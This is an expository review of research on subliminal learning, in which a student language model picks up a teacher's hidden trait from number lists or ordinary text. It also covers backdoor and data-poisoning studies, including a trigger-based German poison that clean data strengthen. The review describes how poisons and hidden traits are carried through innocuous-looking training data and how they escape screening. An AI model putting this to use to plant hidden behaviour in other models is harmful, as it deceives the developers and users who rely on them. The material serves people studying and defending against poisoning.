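A toy experiment with handwritten digits comes close to this setting. The teacher and student are small networks that start from the same random parameters. Each has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs that don't stand for anything. The teacher learns to classify digits with the ten outputs. The student learns only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of pure noise, yet it can then classify digits.

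The theorem guarantees the direction of the student's change but not its size. If the trait hardly changes the teacher's outputs on number prompts, $Jd$ is small and the student learns almost nothing. Real students also train for thousands of steps on sampled, filtered numbers instead of the teacher's full outputs.

The same algebra shows what changes when the student starts elsewhere. Let $J'$ and $d'$ be the corresponding quantities for a student with different initial parameters. Part of its step now goes toward imitating the teacher's general habits, which an owl-free teacher would also have caused. After subtracting that part, the change in the student's trait loss is

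$$\Delta L_T\approx-\alpha\eta\,(J'd')^\top(Jd).$$

$Jd$ describes how a preference for owls changes the teacher's outputs on number prompts, and $J'd'$ describes the same thing for the student. For identical models the product is a squared length, so it cannot be negative. For different models it can have either sign, and it is close to zero if the preference changes the two models' outputs in unrelated ways.

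If transfer depended on features that all models share, like the non-robust features of images, we would expect the product to be clearly positive. If ordinary text linked owls to certain numbers, any model trained on enough text would have learned the link, and GPT-4o's numbers should have worked on Qwen. The theorem gives a sufficient condition for transfer, though many people read it as a necessary one, so it does not rule out transfer between different models.

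### Steering directions and random structure

Two papers from mid-2026 tried to explain why the signal does not transfer to other models. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the student learns a *steering vector*, a fixed direction that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its internal activations. They computed the average change in activations that the system prompt causes (the teacher vector) and the average change that fine-tuning causes (the student vector). The cosine between the two rose steadily during training, but stayed at about 0.1 for students trained on neutral numbers.

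Interventions suggest that these vectors help cause the transfer. When Blank and colleagues removed the teacher vector while the teacher wrote its numbers, students acquired almost none of the trait. Undoing the change along the student vector in a trained student removed more than half of the trait. Across 16 animals, the trait transferred better when the teacher vector steered the original model better (correlation of 0.75).

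To explain the failures between models, they took vectors for ten traits from Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B. They then checked whether steering a model with its own vector made it better at predicting text written by a model with the same trait. Steering reliably helped when the same model had written the text. It helped less between models, and steering OLMo with its own vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. This is good evidence that the vectors have model-specific effects, although the test involved no training on the other model's numbers.

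In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) think the teacher behaves almost like a random network when it generates numbers. A teacher prompted to love cats might produce more nines because cats supposedly have nine lives, a meaningful link that other models could share. Or the system prompt might shift the numbers through accidental connections in the weights, which only a copy of the model would have.

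Hadley and Gultepe tested whether accidental links explain the transfer by adding random noise to the weights of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using the same noisy copy as teacher and student. Noise should obscure meaningful links but add accidental ones. The rise in animal preference was 1.9 times as large with noise as without it in Gemma, and 1.3 times as large in Llama. This supports the accidental-link explanation, but noise might also make a model easier to change. The more telling test would have given the teacher and student *different* noise, which should eliminate transfer if the explanation is right. They did not run this test, so their claim that transfer requires a shared initialization rests on argument rather than measurement.

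Both papers conclude that the signal is model-specific, but they conflict on how students learn it. Hadley and Gultepe found that students copied a steering vector only when a steering vector had also produced the teacher's preference. Students of prompted teachers showed little similarity to the animal's vector. Part of this conflict may come from how the vectors were defined. Hadley and Gultepe computed theirs from requests to describe an animal, whereas Blank and colleagues computed theirs from the system prompt's effect on the number task. But different definitions cannot explain why a steering vector that Hadley and Gultepe trained directly on the prompted teachers' numbers also failed to transfer the preference. The models differed too, and Blank and colleagues found weaker effects in Gemma than in Qwen.

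### Transfer without a shared start

In October 2026, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested directly what teacher and student need to have in common. They used small models whose pretraining is public: Pythia models with 160 or 410 million parameters, and OLMo models with a billion. The Pythia collection includes versions with different initial parameters and different orders of the same training text. (The released versions that should have differed only in their initial parameters turned out not to differ in them at all, so the team retrained two.)

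The teachers learned an animal preference by fine-tuning and then wrote numbers. Tang and colleagues trained many students on these numbers under a range of settings, and an equal number of controls on numbers from the original models. They counted a student as a clear success if it gave the animal a higher probability than *every* control did. The table shows how often this happened and by how much these students exceeded their matched controls.

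| Teacher and student | Successful runs, % | Median increase among them, points | Largest increase, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97 | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia, same initialization, different data order | 47 | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia, different initialization, same data order | 16 | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia, both different | 19 | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo, same model | 86 | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo, same initialization, different training text | 37 | 2.1 | 13.5 |
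| OLMo, different initialization, same training text | 48 | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| OLMo, both different | 37 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia 160M and 410M | 18 | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14 | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Success rates far exceeded chance in every row, so transfer does not require a shared initialization. Sharing one helps a great deal in Pythia, but in OLMo, students that shared only their initial parameters with the teacher did no better than students that shared nothing. The medians leave out the failed runs, so the typical effect between different models is even smaller than the medians. The strongest results between Pythia models often came after long training that had made the students worse at modelling ordinary text.

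These results contradict the strict claim that transfer requires a shared initialisation. They are compatible with both the theorem and the original failures to detect transfer, since an effect of one or two points is easy to miss. Feng, Springer and colleagues (*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, 2026) found a similar gap in larger models. They trained two students on a million number lists from a Qwen2.5-7B model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student answered "cat" 57–80% of the time. A Llama 3.1 8B student did so a few percent of the time, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training.

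Tang and colleagues also tested whether the frequencies of the numbers alone could carry the signal. They recorded how often each number came first in the teacher's lists, then made new lists by drawing every number independently at those frequencies. In Pythia, students trained on these artificial lists kept 40–92% of the transfer between identical models. In OLMo they kept only 5–36%, and in earlier experiments with larger models, shuffling a teacher's numbers removed most of the effect. In some models, then, much of the signal is a slight excess of certain numbers. The student still has to link that excess to an animal, and two models can differ in how they do this.

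Reversing teacher and student often changed the strength of transfer considerably. The first-order formula does not predict this, because the product $(J'd')^\top(Jd)$ is the same in both directions, so a single small step is evidently a poor model of long training. Tang and colleagues trained students from 13 stages of a model's pretraining on numbers written by teachers from the same 13 stages. A simple product of one factor for the teacher and one for the student, corrected for how close together the stages were, fitted much better and explained 95–98% of the variation in Pythia. Some stages produced effective teachers but unresponsive students. A measure of similarity between two models cannot capture this, because it does not distinguish the teacher from the student.

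In a second set of experiments in the same paper, the student wrote ordinary text and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. The preference transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, with no consistent advantage for identical ones. But the teacher's probabilities include those for animal names, which any student with the same vocabulary can use. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, removing the animal names left almost no transfer from the smaller Pythia model to the larger one. These experiments are therefore weak evidence about whether number lists can transfer a preference between different models.

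### How the student is trained

Some of the disagreement comes from training settings. Most of these experiments fine-tune with *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, which freezes each weight matrix and adds a correction

$$\Delta W=BA$$

to it, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices that the student learns. Their width, the *rank*, limits how many independent directions the correction can use. Full fine-tuning has no such limit. Because preferences often failed to transfer under full fine-tuning, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributed the phenomenon to LoRA. It also reported that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks.

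Feng and colleagues showed in November that the peak appeared because the same learning rate was used for all ranks. When the rate was tuned separately for each rank, transfer fell almost steadily as rank increased. After training on the same 25,800 lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a fully fine-tuned student named the cat 3% of the time and a rank-1 student 87% of the time. Other forms of regularization also increased transfer. A rank-128 student trained on 10,000 lists did not acquire the preference at all, but with a penalty on large weights it named the cat about 80% of the time.

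More data also strengthened the transfer. With 500,000 lists, the preference transferred strongly at every LoRA rank and with full fine-tuning, so LoRA is not necessary for the transfer. Adding new lists was much more effective than repeating a small dataset. Feng and colleagues suggest that individual lists get harder to memorize as their number grows, which makes the teacher's general tendencies simpler to learn by comparison.

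This also resolves most of a dispute about whether subliminal learning needs an adaptive optimizer such as Adam. Blank and colleagues concluded that it does. Feng and colleagues produced it with plain stochastic gradient descent from 100,000 different lists, but not from 10,000 lists repeated for the same number of steps. Tang and colleagues produced it in Pythia by combining plain gradient descent with full fine-tuning. The original conclusion holds for small datasets but not in general.

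Regularization has the opposite effect to the one Demontis and colleagues found in small classifiers, where strongly regularized victims were harder to harm by both evasion and poisoning. This is probably because an availability poison has to pull the victim away from a simple rule that fits the clean data, whereas a preference for cats is a simple change to a pretrained model. In one rank-256 student trained with a penalty, a single direction in each weight matrix carried the entire preference, which fits the steering-vector account. If so, a more complex trait should need more capacity. Transfer peaked at ranks of 8 to 64 in the digit experiment, and at ranks of 3 to 8 for a rule about when to answer in French.

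Feng and colleagues report each student at the learning rate that gave the most transfer, which favours the effect. When they instead chose the rate by how well the student predicted new lists, as a developer might, the advantage of low ranks remained for cats and dolphins, but preferences for owls and dogs hardly transferred at any rank.

### Natural text and hidden meaning

Draganov and colleagues found much stronger transfer between model families when the training data were ordinary written answers instead of numbers. They trained students from three families on text from a Gemma-3 teacher with a hidden favourable attitude to Ronald Reagan or to Catholicism. A Qwen3 student named Reagan as its favourite in 96% of answers, a Llama 3.1 student in 74% and a Gemma-4 student in 6%. The order was different for Catholicism, with 12% for Qwen3, 40% for Llama and 38% for Gemma-4. Control students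 never named Reagan or Catholicism.

One explanation is that the text still contains faint traces of its subject. Feng and colleagues describe follow-up work in which language models and people could often identify the hidden attitude by reading the data. They also found words associated with Catholicism, such as "reverence", in about one answer in two hundred. When they regenerated the data and had a different model screen it, rank-1 students named Catholicism about half as often. This comparison, which used one training run, suggests that the traces contribute to the effect but doesn't show that they are its only cause.

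If leaked meaning does explain the transfer, these data work much as the feature account predicts. Any model that has learned English links "reverence" to religion, so a poison that relies on this link should work across model families. Number lists have no such shared meaning. Subliminal learning from numbers and transfer through written answers would then be different phenomena, and evidence about one would not settle disputes about the other.

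The changing order of the students is harder to explain. Qwen3 was at opposite ends of the susceptibility rankings for Reagan and Catholicism. If transfer depended only on how similar a student was to the teacher, the most susceptible student for Reagan should also be among the most susceptible for Catholicism.

Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) tested more conventional poisons in *Pick Your Poison*, and the behaviour that the attacker wanted also affected their results. These poisons create a *backdoor*, a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a *trigger*, such as a fixed phrase. The researchers chose sets of poisoned examples that worked well on LLaMA-3-8B and tried them unchanged on nine other models. On each model, they compared the best of ten chosen sets with the best of ten random ones. The chosen sets did better on six of the nine models when the behaviour was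 refusing harmless requests, on six when it was complying with harmful ones, and on four when it was printing a fixed command.

Winning 16 of the 27 comparisons is weak evidence of transfer, because coin tosses would produce at least that many wins about 22% of the time. The averages are somewhat more informative. For the command, the chosen sets had an advantage over random ones within the LLaMA family but not outside it. For the other two behaviours, the advantage was similar within and outside the family.

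A comparison by Muhamed and colleagues bears more directly on the gradient account. For each of ten models, they used the model's gradients to score how much each example would contribute to the backdoor, then tested every resulting set on all ten models. For all three behaviours, the set chosen with a model's own gradients was never the best one for that model. If these poisons transferred because the models' gradients matched, a model should usually be its own best surrogate. However, the scores were often poor predictors even on the model used to compute them, so the result may reflect poor estimates rather than a flaw in the gradient account.

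### Clean data that make a poison stronger

In most of the image experiments, adding clean data weakened the poison or left it unchanged. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which a poison does nothing until the victim also trains on clean data.

In their main experiment, Clarke and colleagues instructed a Qwen3-8B teacher to answer in German and had it write 5,000 number lists for requests that mentioned the name Michael. A student trained on only these lists never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users without the German instruction. A student trained on the mixture answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that did not. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for as many steps as the mixture required had no effect, and training on twenty times as many poisoned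 lists without clean ones produced German at most 4% of the time.

A small regression model offers an explanation. Every poisoned example has two features, the number task and the name Michael, so the data cannot show which of them goes with German. Let $u$ be the weight that the student gives to the task and $v$ the weight it gives to the name. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the student minimizes

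$$n_p(1-u-v)^2+n_c\,u^2+a\,u^2+c\,v^2 ,$$

where $a$ and $c$ are penalties on changing the original model. The solution for the name is

$$v=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+n_c)} .$$

Clarke and colleagues assume that $c$ is much larger than $a$, because the name is a small part of the prompt. With their illustrative values of 50 for $a$ and 1,500 for $c$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give the name a weight of 0.03. The student associates German with the number task, so German does not appear in ordinary conversation. Adding 100,000 clean examples raises the weight to 0.76, because in the clean lists the task does not go with German.

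The effect needs both the trigger and the contrast. It disappeared in all nine settings in which Clarke and colleagues removed the names from the data, and also when they replaced the clean number lists with general instructions. The need for a trigger reconciles the effect with the seemingly conflicting finding by Feng and colleagues that clean answers weakened the Reagan data of Draganov and colleagues at every rank, because those data had no trigger to which the student could attribute the attitude.

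The effect does not depend on subliminal learning either. Clarke and colleagues trained an image classifier on data that included 500 digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch and the label 7. The patch then made the classifier misread only 9.8% of other digits as 7. Adding 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5%, while adding 9,000 clean digits from other classes lowered it to 6.2%.

Evasion has no counterpart to this effect, because the victim finishes training before the attack. The redefined gradient account can accommodate the effect for poisons, because the poisoning gradient depends on the clean data through the Hessian. In the regression, changing the task weight to fit the poison raises the loss on the clean lists more than changing the name weight does. The least-squares example with identical models and different data worked the same way. A strong poison could therefore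 look harmless when tested on a surrogate trained without the victim's clean data.

### Shared and private spaces

A result about evasion suggests another way to distinguish attacks that transfer from those that do not. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that attacks on a model's inputs can transfer because all models receive the same inputs, while attacks on its internal representations usually do not because each model has its own representations.

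Their proof uses two models that compute the same function. One turns an input $x$ into a representation $\phi(x)$ and outputs $w^\top\phi(x)$. The other represents the input as $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and compensates with weights $Q^\top w$. Any change to $x$ affects both outputs equally, but a change $\delta$ to the representation alters the first output by $w^\top\delta$ and the second by $w^\top Q\delta$. If $Q$ is a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, the second effect is as likely to help the victim as to harm it, and is typically $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ times the size of the first, or about 3.5% when $H = 512$.

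Experiments followed the same pattern. Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seeds. Pixel perturbations worked nearly as well on new networks as on the surrogates. Perturbations of the internal layers lost much of their effect, though those applied to the earliest layer lost the least. In language models, adversarial vectors inserted in place of words mostly failed on other models, although earlier researchers had transferred attacks made of ordinary text.

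The division is harder to apply to poisons, because all of them are inputs but not all of them transfer. Whether a poison transfers depends on whether the victim responds to it as the surrogate would. A feature-collision poison, for example, is an ordinary image file, but it usually fails when the victim's feature extractor differs from the surrogate's. Number lists seem to be similar. They don't work on every language model, since the teacher encodes its preference through links that are mostly specific to that teacher. Autoregressive noise, by contrast, transfers widely because every convolutional network can detect it.

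Understood this way, the division predicts some results that the older accounts miss. The feature account doesn't explain why subliminal learning fails between competent models, and surrogate capacity doesn't explain why numbers generated by GPT-4o fail to pass a trait to Qwen when numbers from another copy of Qwen succeed. But the division is a matter of degree. Pythia and OLMo models with different initial parameters share enough for weak transfer, and the ranking of student models can change with the trait.

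The distinction between input attacks and internal attacks is also easy to adjust after the fact. Earlier researchers had found that adversarial images did not transfer between models that handle both images and text. Gupta and colleagues classify those attacks as closer to internal ones, because the language part of such a model receives the image only after another network has processed it. Pixels are ordinarily considered inputs, so this looks like a convenient exception. However, they also predicted from it that such images should transfer between models whose processed image representations are sufficiently alike, and they report that this happens.

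Even a precise measure of what two models share would leave out the training process. The same cat-loving numbers affected one Qwen student strongly and another hardly at all, depending on how many directions each could change, and clean lists made the German poison work although the poison and the starting model stayed the same. Such a measure could at best show whether a signal is available to the victim. The product $(J'd')^\top(Jd)$ is a natural candidate because it can be computed for two models with the same vocabulary before either is trained on the other's numbers. The steering test of Blank and colleagues comes close to this product. It measures whether moving one model toward a trait helps that model predict text from another model with the trait. They ran the test on only one pair of model families, and nobody has checked whether its results predict how much a student learns.
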